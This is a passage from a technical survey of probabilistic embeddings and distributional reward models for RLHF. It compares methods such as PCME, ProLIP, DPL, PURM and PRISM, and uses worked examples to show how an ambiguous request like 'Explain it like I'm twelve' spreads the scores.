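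The regularizer's weight largely determines how wide the distributions are. Raising it from a tenth of its usual value to ten times that value increased the same measure of width from 1.1 to 37.6 but hardly changed retrieval. An embedding's absolute width therefore means little, but comparing the widths of two captions embedded by the same model can still be informative.

### General and specific texts

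A caption like "photo" fits every photograph, so its distribution ought to cover those of more specific captions. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training*, found that training on matches alone doesn't reliably produce this. Their model, ProLIP, adds a loss based on the following test of whether a distribution with density $p_1$ lies inside one with density $p_2$:

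$$H(1 \subset 2) = \log\int p_1^2\,p_2\,dx \;-\; \log\int p_1\,p_2^2\,dx$$

Squaring $p_1$ gives more weight to the region where the first distribution is concentrated, so the first integral is large if the second distribution also has a lot of probability there. Training pushes $H$ to be positive in two situations. The first is a caption paired with its image, where the caption's distribution should include the image's because a caption leaves out most of what a photo shows. The second is a text or image with 75% of its content masked, whose distribution should include that of the complete version.

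The test is less about inclusion than it appears. For one-dimensional Gaussians whose centers are a distance $\delta$ apart, working out the integrals gives

$$H = \log\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{2\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+2\sigma_2^2} + \delta^2\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2+2\sigma_2^2}\right)$$

This is positive whenever the second distribution is wider, wherever the two centers are. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, $H$ is 0.49 if the centers coincide and 6.05 if they are 10 apart, although the distributions then hardly overlap. Chun and colleagues write that the test is negative in both directions when neither distribution contains the other, but that is impossible because swapping the two distributions in the definition reverses its sign. These flaws do little harm in ProLIP because the matching loss already pulls the centers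 of matching pairs together. A developer who wanted to check whether "Explain it like I'm twelve" covers "Explain it simply" would need a different test.

### How much distributions improve matching

The gains over comparable models that use points are mostly small:

| Method and test | Points | Distributions |
|---|---|---|
| PCME, finding captions for bird photos (precision) | 24.7% | 26.3% |
| PCME, finding captions for COCO photos (precision) | 34.0% | 34.1% |
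| PCME++, COCO with additional verified matches (precision) | 41.2% | 42.1% |
| ProLIP, classifying ImageNet photos (accuracy) | 67.2% | 67.8% |

The last row compares ProLIP with CLIP, a widely used model with point embeddings, after each was trained on 1.28 billion examples. ProLIP reached 74.6% with ten times as many examples.

Much of the benefit comes from training with distributions, and using their widths after training adds little. On the bird photos, PCME scored 26.1% when it compared only the centers of its distributions, nearly as high as with the full method. PCME++ had the same precision on COCO either way. The distance formula helps explain this, because a caption's variance adds the same amount to its distance from every photo and so can't change which photo is closest.

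Distributions helped more with large encoders. With the largest encoder Chun tested, PCME++ had a precision of 42.1%, compared with 35.6% and 20.2% for two methods that use points instead. But Chun chose the training settings, such as the learning rate, using one of the point methods with a small encoder, so better settings for the large encoder might have narrowed the gap.

PCME's original advantage also depended on its measure of precision, which counted a caption as a plausible match if it and the photo were labeled with nearly the same kinds of objects. PCME scored 34.1% on this measure, while VSRN, a strong method that uses point embeddings, scored 29.7%. *Uncertainty-based Cross-Modal Retrieval with Probabilistic Representations* (Pishdad, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead used matches based on human similarity judgments, and VSRN scored 34.3% to PCME's 29.5%. With probabilistic embeddings,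 VSRN's precision was 34.5%.

*Distribution-Alignment Bridge for Uncertainty-Aware Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2026) extends the approach to video. It represents texts and videos as Gaussians, and estimates the variance of a video's Gaussian from differences between the video's frames. *FUSE* (2026) fits distributions on top of an already trained vision-language model without retraining it. A developer of reward models might do the same with an existing text encoder.

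### What the width measures

A wide distribution would be most useful to a reward model if it meant that people use the phrase for different things. But a phrase could also get a wide distribution because it lacks detail, is rare, or has unreliable training labels.

The best evidence links wider distributions to less detailed wording. Chun and colleagues found that the distributions for captions widened as they erased more words. ProLIP used captions that people had checked at four levels of detail, such as "water sports", "kite surfing" and two longer descriptions of a kite surfer. In 90% of comparisons between neighboring levels, the more general caption had the larger variance.

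Pishdad and colleagues ran a controlled test with 2,000 photos. From each photo they cropped one object, then a larger area containing that object and another. The larger crop had the wider distribution. But joining the two objects' captions with "and" produced a narrower distribution than the first caption had alone. Their explanation is that a photo showing more things fits more captions, while adding things to a caption reduces the number of photos it fits.

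Unlike with text, ProLIP's most uncertain images tend to be single objects on a white background, and its more certain ones are complex scenes. Chun and colleagues attribute such differences to the training data. If each caption describes a different part of a photo, a busy photo has many different captions. If captions describe the whole scene, a plain photo of a book may have more varied captions, since one person gives the title and another describes the product. The width of an embedding therefore depends on which image-caption pairs the developer collected, as well as on the text or image itself.

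The variance also depends on the loss. In a small ablation of ProLIP, the average variance was 0.075 for texts and 0.328 for images when the model trained without either inclusion loss. Adding the loss that trains captions to include their images changed the averages to 0.232 for texts and 0.008 for images. The ProLIP paper says the greater uncertainty of texts matches intuition, but this loss trains the model to produce it.

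There is little evidence on whether a wording's rarity affects the width of its distribution. Some long captions of almost meaningless advertising text about invoice templates have wide distributions in ProLIP. But in a set of about three million captions, the one with the narrowest distribution was also very odd. It starts "gangsta rap artist told by person". None of these studies varied how common a phrase is while keeping its meaning fixed.

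Unreliable labels widen distributions. In Chun's artificial test, some points were uncertain only because their labels varied at random, and PCME++ gave them nearly twice the variance of the others. COCO's false negatives could likewise widen the distribution of a clear caption, and careless annotators could widen that of a clear request.

Several projects try to separate these causes. *GeoFlowVLM* (2026) distinguishes the ambiguity of one-to-many matches from uncertainty about inputs unlike the training data, and estimates both from a single model of image and text embeddings. *CoMet* (2026) proposes a division into context and multiplicity. The same difficulty arises with text alone. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) attributes wide distributions to "ambiguous or noisy text inputs", although a reward model should treat an ambiguous request very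 differently from a garbled one. Even when requests aren't garbled, width could be hard to interpret. "Explain it at my level" and "Explain it like I'm twelve" could have equally wide distributions, but only the first calls for a clarifying question.

### Choosing among 80 wordings

The closest thing to a test on different wordings of a request comes from image classification. CLIP recognizes a ferret by comparing a photo with texts such as "a photo of a ferret", and averaging over 80 such templates works better than using one. Some of the templates mean nearly the same thing, while others, such as "the origami ferret", describe something else. If unclear wordings had wider distributions, dropping the templates with the widest distributions should improve accuracy.

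With PCME++, dropping them raised accuracy from 34.2% to 41.8%. However, Chun acknowledges using the test images to choose how many templates to keep for each class. Keeping the same number for every class raised accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. With ProLIP, two ways of filtering by width raised it by 0.03 and 0.07 points.

ProLIP gained more, about one point, when it used five labeled photos per class to weight the templates. For black-footed ferrets, "a photo of my black-footed ferret" received more than half of the weight because most of the photos showed pets. The width of the text's distribution could not have revealed this. For a reward model, the equivalent of the labeled photos would be a few replies that the user had already accepted or rejected.

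### From the embedding to a reward

Language-conditioned reward models normally represent an instruction as a point. *Masked IRL* (2025), which learns rewards for robots from demonstrations and instructions, passes each instruction through a frozen language model to get one vector $h$. Small networks turn $h$ into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which change the description of the robot's state from $s$ to $\gamma \odot s + \beta$, where $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. Another network turns the result into a reward. In the simpler design of *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025), the reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a camera image and an instruction.

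Either design could take a distribution $q(h \mid u)$ over embeddings of the wording $u$ in place of the single vector. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this in a preference model or a language-conditioned reward model, so this step is a proposal. The model would draw $M$ samples $h_1, \dots, h_M$ from the distribution, score the reply $y$ with each of them, and average:

$$\bar r(u,y) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim q(h\mid u)}\big[r(h,y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r(h_m,y)$$

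Equivalent wordings should then have overlapping distributions. If two distributions are identical, every reply gets the same average score under both. If they overlap partly, a reply's two average scores can differ by at most the width of the score range times the share of probability that doesn't overlap. Suppose "Explain it simply" and "Use plain language" are one-dimensional Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.5 and centers 0.2 apart. About 16% of their probability doesn't overlap, so on a scale from −1 to 2 the two averages differ by less than half a point. With a standard deviation of 0.05, about 95% doesn't overlap and the limit is almost the full range of the scale, although the averages may still agree if the reward function is flat in that region.

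Training with the PCME++ distance doesn't optimize for overlap between distributions. The distance between two identical distributions is twice the total variance of either one, so it is larger when they are wide than when they are narrow. To make the distributions of paraphrases overlap, a developer would have to add a loss that pulls them together. Like a consistency penalty on scores, that loss would merge wordings with different intents if the data wrongly labeled them as paraphrases.

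A vague wording should have a wide distribution so that the samples cover everything it might mean. But averaging the scores makes use of the width only if the reward function is curved. For small variances,

$$\bar r(u,y) \approx r(\mu,y) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,\frac{\partial^2 r}{\partial h_k^2}$$

where the derivatives are taken at the mean $\mu$. If the reward is a straight-line function of $h$, the second term is zero and the distribution might as well be a point. With a cosine reward, averaging over directions spread evenly around the mean shrinks all scores by the same factor. With the negative of the PCME++ distance as the reward, a wider request lowers the score of every reply by the same amount. Neither change affects which reply wins in best-of-n.

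Keeping the individual samples preserves more information than averaging them. Let $h=-1$ stand for an adult reader and $h=1$ for a child, and let reply A (plain, adult) score $1.25-0.75h$ and reply B (the castle story) score $1.25+0.75h$. Each reply then scores 2.0 with its intended reader and 0.5 with the other. With 60% of the probability at −1 and 40% at 1, A averages 1.4 and B averages 1.1, the same scores that a single point at −0.2 would give. The individual samples show that A leads by 1.5 points in 60% of cases and trails by 1.5 in the other 40%. If everyone were nearly indifferent, A could have the same average lead, but it would lead by about 0.3 in every sample. A system that could distinguish these two situations could ask the user who the explanation is for when the samples disagree.

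This works because every reply is scored with the same samples of $h$. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead learns a distribution over each reply's score, which does not necessarily show whether reply A scores high in the cases where reply B scores low.

Ordinary preference data may be too sparse to teach a model such a distribution. If each user makes only one comparison, the loss is the same whether users form two opposed groups or are all nearly indifferent, and the regularizer would strongly influence how wide the distribution is. Repeated choices by the same users would help, because someone who picks the castle story for vaccines might also pick a children's story about volcanoes.

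### Two meanings under one Gaussian

A Gaussian has a single peak, at its mean, so if a phrase has two separate meanings, the best-fitting Gaussian peaks between them. For the 60/40 split above, the Gaussian with the correct mean and variance is centered at −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.98. It puts about 38% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no users.

This can change which reply wins. Suppose each reply suits one kind of reader and its score falls off quickly for others, following $2e^{-2(h-c)^2}$, where $c$ is the reader it suits best. Reply A has $c=-1$ and reply B has $c=1$. Reply E, with $c=0$, is a muddled compromise that interrupts the adult explanation with bits of the castle story. Its average score depends on how the model represents "Explain it like I'm twelve":

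| Representation of the request | A: plain, adult | B: castle story | E: compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate meanings, 60/40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| One Gaussian | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| One point at the average | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.85 |

The Gaussian improves on the point, but it still gives the highest rank to E, the one reply that neither group wants. Best-of-n would select E whenever it was available, and reinforcement learning would train the policy to write more replies like it.

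The ProLIP paper responds to this objection by arguing that a mixture of several Gaussians is unnecessary. It proves that the expected squared distance between two mixtures, each with two equally likely parts, equals the distance between two single Gaussians with four times as many dimensions. The proof is correct, but it applies only to that distance, which depends only on the means and variances of the distributions. A loss based on it therefore can't teach a model that a text has two separate meanings. With a curved reward function like the one in the table, it also matters where the probability lies, so extra dimensions don't help if the distribution still peaks between the meanings.

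*GeoFlowVLM* avoids the restriction by learning its distribution with flow matching, which gradually transforms simple noise into the data distribution and can produce several peaks. For "Explain it like I'm twelve", a mixture of two narrow Gaussians with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would be enough to rank A first again.

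## Outputting a distribution of scores instead of one score

A reward model can also represent each text as a single point but output a distribution of scores. One reason to do this is hidden context, which is information that affects human judgments but isn't given to the model, such as what a user means by "Explain it like I'm twelve". *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what ordinary training does when context is hidden. The analysis also covers annotators with different tastes, datasets that mix labeling criteria, and careless labeling.

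### How comparisons add up a divided group

Suppose 60% of the people who type the phrase mean it as an idiom. They value reply A (plain, adult) at 1.0 and reply B (the castle story) at 0.9. The other 40% are asking on behalf of a real child and value A at 0 and B at 1.0. B's mean value is 0.94 and A's is 0.6. But A wins 60% of comparisons because the larger group slightly prefers it, so a Bradley–Terry reward model learns to score A about 0.41 higher than B.

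More comparisons wouldn't help, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers but not by how much. If the idiom group valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.9, A would still win 60% of the time, but B's mean would fall to 0.46 and A would be the better choice on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the mean values from comparisons alone. Direct ratings do record how much someone values each reply, and a model that fits them by least squares converges to the mean.

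With more than two replies, ordinary training follows a voting rule called the *Borda count*, under which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. For a set of replies $\mathcal{A}$, the count is equivalent to a reply's average win rate:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{A}} P(y \succ y')$$

The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues is that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the replies by their Borda counts. The proof rests on the point where training stops. Apart from a small correction for regularization, the wins that the model predicts for each reply then equal the wins it actually had:

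$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}} = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

A reply with more wins in total needs a higher score to satisfy this equation.

Now add reply C, the technical one, and suppose both groups value it at 0.5:

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain, adult | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: castle story | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
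| C: technical | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, about 0.3 above A. The model predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, although annotators choose A in 60% of direct comparisons between the two. So which reply scores highest under "like I'm twelve" depends on whether annotators also saw a technical reply that hardly anyone wanted.

Under this rule, annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the idiom group pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would come first.

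Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which greatly harms the few who need it. A model of mean values would keep it in. But they also warn that a rule that follows the strongest preferences may give control to a small group with extreme ones, so the mean is not the right choice in every case.

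The Borda count and the mean generally rank replies in the same order if hidden context, such as ordinary carelessness, adds the same kind of independent noise to the value of every reply. The rankings can differ when the differences are systematic, such as when two groups mean different things by one phrase.

### Distributional preference learning

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning (DPL), still trains on comparisons but outputs a distribution of values for each response. Its *mean-and-variance* version outputs a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. When an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, the loss is

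$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw for $y$ exceeds a random draw for $y'$. The *categorical* version spreads probability over a fixed list of evenly spaced values, so it can represent two separate peaks. Its loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that $y$ draws the higher value, with ties counting as half a win. Both versions draw the two values independently, which loses track of who wants what.

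A model can learn a spread from labels that contain no numbers because the spread affects how often a response beats different rivals. For example, if a weak rival has a mean of −1 and a strong one has a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, a response with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation beats the weak rival 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. If the response's standard deviation is 2, those rates become 69% and 31%. A divisive response thus beats strong rivals more often, and weak rivals less often, than its mean alone would suggest. A dataset that shows each response only once or twice contains little of this pattern for any single response, so the model has to generalize from similar ones.

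The loss also doesn't fix the scale. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves it unchanged, so a spread has meaning only in relation to the differences between responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore summarize hidden context with a ratio borrowed from regression, the share of variance that the visible inputs explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}$$

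In the example with only A and B, the means are 0.6 and 0.94, so the variance between them is 0.029. Opinions of A have a variance of 0.24 and opinions of B a variance of 0.0024, which average 0.121. That gives an $r^2$ of 0.19, so hidden context accounts for 81% of the variation.

The paper tests ordinary training and DPL in a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone. An option at 0.8 or above is worth twice its number half of the time and nothing otherwise. Its mean value is therefore still its own number, but the Borda count ranks option 0.9 level with option 0.4. Ordinary training reproduced the Borda order, while DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

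### A test on two mixed objectives

For a realistic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. In half of the comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers know which criterion applied to each comparison, but the input to a reward model trained on the whole dataset doesn't include it, so the criterion is hidden context.

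The explained variance fell when they mixed the two halves:

| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

This is good evidence that DPL can detect a hidden criterion in a dataset as a whole. The numbers aren't an absolute measure, though, because the two versions' results differ by up to 0.26 on the same data. A developer would need a comparable dataset without the hidden criterion to know that 0.53 is low.

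The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. For each prompt, the reward models scored one safe and one harmful response. The last column of the table gives accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
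|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When responses were ranked by the means of their score distributions, both DPL models scored the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from *risk-averse* scoring, which replaces the mean with a low point of the distribution, here the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below. A harmful but helpful response scores well by one criterion and badly by the other, so it has a wide distribution and a low 1% point. With risk-averse scoring, the categorical model scored the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time, compared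 with 25.1% for the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. The experiment tested only which of two ready-made responses the reward models score higher, so it doesn't show what a policy would do after training on these scores.

### When to penalize the spread

For a Gaussian, the 1% point is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Other rules subtract a multiple of the variance, or take the lowest score from a group of reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these rules are special cases of one formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the distribution of scores with a worse one but pays for the change in proportion to its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. The worst score that the adversary can bring about is

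$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

Here $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty on the change. Hahami and colleagues give it the same value as the weight of the penalty that keeps a policy near its reference model, although they note that the two could differ. The formula approaches the mean score when $\tau$ is very large and the lowest possible score when $\tau$ is very small. For a Gaussian, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\tau)$.

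A risk-averse rule can do harm when the spread comes from two groups with different intents. Return to the earlier scores for "like I'm twelve", under which 60% of users score A at 2.0 and B at 0.5 and the other 40% do the reverse. Suppose also that everyone scores reply E, the muddled compromise, at 0.6:

| Reply | Mean | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain, adult | 1.40 | 1.13 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
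| B: castle story | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| E: compromise | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With strong risk aversion, E wins, although each user would much prefer one of the other two. The Gaussian shortcut makes this worse. At $\tau = 0.1$, it scores A at −1.3, far below the lowest score any user gives A.

Penalizing the spread makes sense for harmful responses because a developer may want both criteria to hold at once. When a phrase has two meanings, each user intends only one, so asking which one they meant would serve everyone better than giving a reply that nobody minds much. Hahami and colleagues also use ordinary Bayesian averaging, with no adversary, to derive a formula with the opposite signs, in which uncertainty raises the score. So the mathematics doesn't settle whether a spread should count against a response. They add that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks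 the reward model's epistemic uncertainty, and DPL's variance measures something else.

### Later designs

If comparisons don't show how strongly people feel, a developer can ask people to judge single responses instead. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DPRM, a model that predicts what share of people would put a response into each of six categories. The categories combine three levels of helpfulness with "harmless" or "harmful", and each has a fixed reward, from 1 for a helpful and harmless response to −3 for one that is neither. New judgments update the shares as a running average.

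DPRM's loss weights each misplaced share of people by the difference in reward between the predicted category and the correct one. If the model wrongly moves 10% of people from a category with a reward of 0.5 to one with a reward of −1, the loss is 0.15. If it moves them to the category with a reward of −3, the loss is 0.35. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for categories, treats the two mistakes alike.

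To train a policy, Li and colleagues reduce the shares to their expected reward. This is the mean value rather than the Borda count, so DPRM could rank the castle story first with the values from the first example. But its result depends on rewards set by hand and on labels from a language model. The researchers had no real crowd data, so they had the model play characters such as a chief executive or a teenager.

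In a test on unfamiliar prompts, people chose among responses from five versions of Llama 2 7B. They chose the version trained with DPRM 29.7% of the time and the one trained with an ordinary reward model 17.0% of the time. They chose the version trained with DPRM using a cross-entropy loss only 17.8% of the time. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from DPRM's usual loss, which accounts for how bad each mistake is, and hardly at all from predicting a distribution.

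*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* went back to ordinary comparisons. Its model, PURM, outputs a Gaussian for each response and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over it:

$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_{t}\!\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}\right], \qquad t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(y)-\mu(y'),\; \sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2\big)$$

Training narrows the score distributions when the model ranks a pair correctly and widens them when it doesn't. PURM scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.9% for a standard reward model and 84.8% for the average of five standard models, which takes five times as much compute to run.

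PURM measures a response's uncertainty by the average overlap between its score distribution and those of other responses, rather than by the distribution's width. For two Gaussians with the same mean, the overlap is $\sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}$. This equals 1 if their widths match, however narrow they are, and 0.44 if one is ten times as wide as the other. A response that everyone agrees is average can therefore count as more uncertain than one that divides people sharply.

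A third method, the ordinal model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, gets a distribution without a new output layer. It prompts a language model for a rating from 1 to 9 and uses the probability of each digit. Training raises the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating, and the final score is the average rating, weighted by the digit probabilities. Using the most probable digit instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 percentage points, mainly because it produced many ties.

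The best evidence for this design is that switching the same 32-billion-parameter model to the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. A further step uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to shift probability toward ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3, respectively. This reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%, making the ratings more trustworthy as absolute judgments.

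According to the paper, the variance of the ratings reflects the model's confidence, and several peaks can reflect disagreement among annotators. But comparisons between two replies don't determine which reply's scores are spread out. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time. The model could always give B a 5 and give A a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. It could also always give A a 5 and give B a 9 with probability 0.4 and a 1 with probability 0.6. Both outputs predict the 60% exactly and have the lowest possible loss, but A is the divisive reply in the first and B in the second. Only ratings, or comparisons with other replies, could show which reply is actually divisive.

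Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use several Gaussians for each response. PRISM has eight small scoring heads on top of a frozen language model, and each head outputs its own mean and variance. During the first stage of training, each head learns less from the pairs it is unsure about:

$$P_k(y \succ y') \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-m_k}}, \qquad m_k = \frac{\mu_k(y)-\mu_k(y')}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\big(\sigma_k(y)^2+\sigma_k(y')^2\big)}}$$

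A large variance shrinks $m_k$, which pulls the prediction toward 50% and weakens the training signal for the means. This lets the heads specialize in different kinds of pairs. In the second stage, the heads stay fixed, and a *router* learns to weight them according to the prompt and any added context.

The heads specialized even though no labels assigned them specialties. One was best at judging humor and storytelling, and another at rigor and factual accuracy. On RPR, a dataset in which a change of context can reverse the preferred response, the heads formed two groups with opposite preferences.

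PRISM reached 83.2% accuracy on RPR, compared with 65.9% for a single Bradley–Terry head. The comparison favors PRISM, which also trained on examples with context labels. MiCRo, an earlier mixture model with the same kind of supervision, reached 82.2%, so most of PRISM's gain on RPR probably comes from knowing the context, and the Gaussians add about one point. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, PRISM scored 79.1%, MiCRo 78.3% and the single head 76.3%.

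### Checking the distributions against people

Accuracy on comparisons doesn't show whether a model's distributions resemble the spread of human opinion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) checks this directly by comparing a model's scores with repeated human ratings of the same responses on a scale from 0 to 4. The model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a score, as image generators do to produce pictures. Repeating this many times for one response gives a sample of scores whose distribution can have any shape.

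People's helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the responses, and included both low and high ratings for 24%. The model's distributions were on average 0.80 points away from the human ones, compared with 1.03 points for a fixed distribution used for every response. On ratings of correctness, the model was also closer by this measure, but the fixed distribution was closer by two others.

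The model's helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that received both low and high human ratings, but also for 38% of those on which people nearly agreed. Separate clusters are therefore weak evidence that people disagree about a particular response.

Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean score when choosing the best of several responses, but this raised accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Skipping the 30% of decisions that the model was least certain about raised it by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark. Their measure of certainty also depends on the gap between the mean scores, which an ordinary reward model also provides, so part of this gain may not require a distribution. The spread still seems more useful for flagging uncertain decisions than for choosing responses.

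### Four sources of the same spread

A wide distribution of scores can come from noise between repeated judgments, from different wordings of one intent, from different intents, or from too little training data. Take one request, "Explain how vaccines work like I'm twelve", and reply A. A developer wants training labels and has a judge rate the reply from 1 to 10. Two of the judge's instructions spell out the adult meaning of the request and two spell out the literal one, and the judge runs twice with each:

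| Intent | Instruction to the judge | First run | Second run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult reader | "Rate this for an adult with no background" | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Adult reader | "Rate how well this suits an adult newcomer" | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Child | "Rate this for a twelve-year-old" | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Child | "Rate how well this suits a child of twelve" | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The law of total variance splits the spread of these ratings exactly. With $r$ for the rating, $u$ for the wording of the instruction and $z$ for the intent,

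$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid u,z)\big]}_{\text{repeat noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[r \mid u,z] \mid z)\big]}_{\text{wording within an intent}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid z]\big)}_{\text{between intents}}$$

Each rating is 1 point from the mean for its instruction, so repeat noise contributes 1 to the variance. Each instruction's mean is 1 point from the mean for its intent, so wording also contributes 1. The means for the two intents are 7 and 3, each 2 points from the overall mean of 5, so intent contributes 4. The total variance is 6.

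A reward model that trains on these labels reads the request and the reply but not the judge's instructions. It receives the numbers 9, 7, 7, 5, 5, 3, 3 and 1 in no particular order, and the same eight numbers could have come about quite differently:

| How the eight ratings arose | Repeat noise | Wording | Intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Adult: 9, 7 and 3, 1; child: 7, 5 and 5, 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
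| Adult: 9, 1 and 7, 3; child: 7, 3 and 5, 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A perfect distributional reward model would output the same distribution in all three cases, although each calls for a different response. If the spread comes from different intents, the system should find out who the explanation is for. If it comes from the wording of the instructions, the developer should repair the judge. If it comes from noise, averaging more runs is enough. A mixture of Gaussians or a sampler with no fixed shape can't distinguish the cases either, because the distributions have the same shape.

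Uncertainty from lack of data comes from the model rather than the labels, and a developer can measure it by training several reward models on different samples of the data. If five of them gave reply A mean scores of 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, their disagreement would add a variance of 0.5 to the other 6. More training data would shrink the 0.5 but not the 6. DPL deliberately leaves out the variance from lack of data, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that its distributions need not narrow to a point even with unlimited data.

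*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, makes the same distinction. It treats ensembles (groups of separately trained models) and Bayesian methods as measuring uncertainty from lack of data, and models that predict a mean and a variance as measuring uncertainty from noise in the labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the first kind from disagreement among several value networks and the second from repeated annotations. But repeated annotations don't separate the effects of noise, wording and intent.

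The designs differ in what their developers take the spread to mean:

| Model | Output for one response | Training labels | Intended meaning of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | one Gaussian, or probabilities of fixed values | comparisons | hidden context of any kind |
| DPRM | shares of people in six categories | simulated verdicts | differences of opinion |
| PURM | one Gaussian | comparisons | inconsistent labels and unfamiliar inputs |
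| Ordinal model | probabilities of ratings 1 to 9 | comparisons, some with quality labels | low confidence and disagreement |
| PRISM | several Gaussians | comparisons, some with context | preferences between heads, lack of knowledge within each |
| Diffusion model | samples of any shape | ratings or comparisons | human disagreement |

In PURM's own tests, its uncertainty rose as the researchers reversed more of the training labels, up to half of them, and it also rose on unfamiliar material such as legal questions and Japanese text. Both increases make sense, but a developer who sees a high value can't tell whether unreliable labels or unfamiliar material caused it.

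PRISM is the most explicit attempt to separate lack of knowledge from disagreement, but its evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that the average spread was 25% higher on unfamiliar benchmarks than on the test data, which fits their reading of the variance as lack of knowledge. However, their derivation shows that a head's variance also rises when labels conflict, which can happen when two groups have clear but different preferences.

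None of these models was designed to isolate the effect of wording. Isolating it requires labels like those in the vaccine table, with several wordings for each intent and repeated runs for each wording. Two runs per wording are barely enough, because averaging two noisy ratings only halves the noise variance, and a naive calculation would count the remaining half as an effect of wording.

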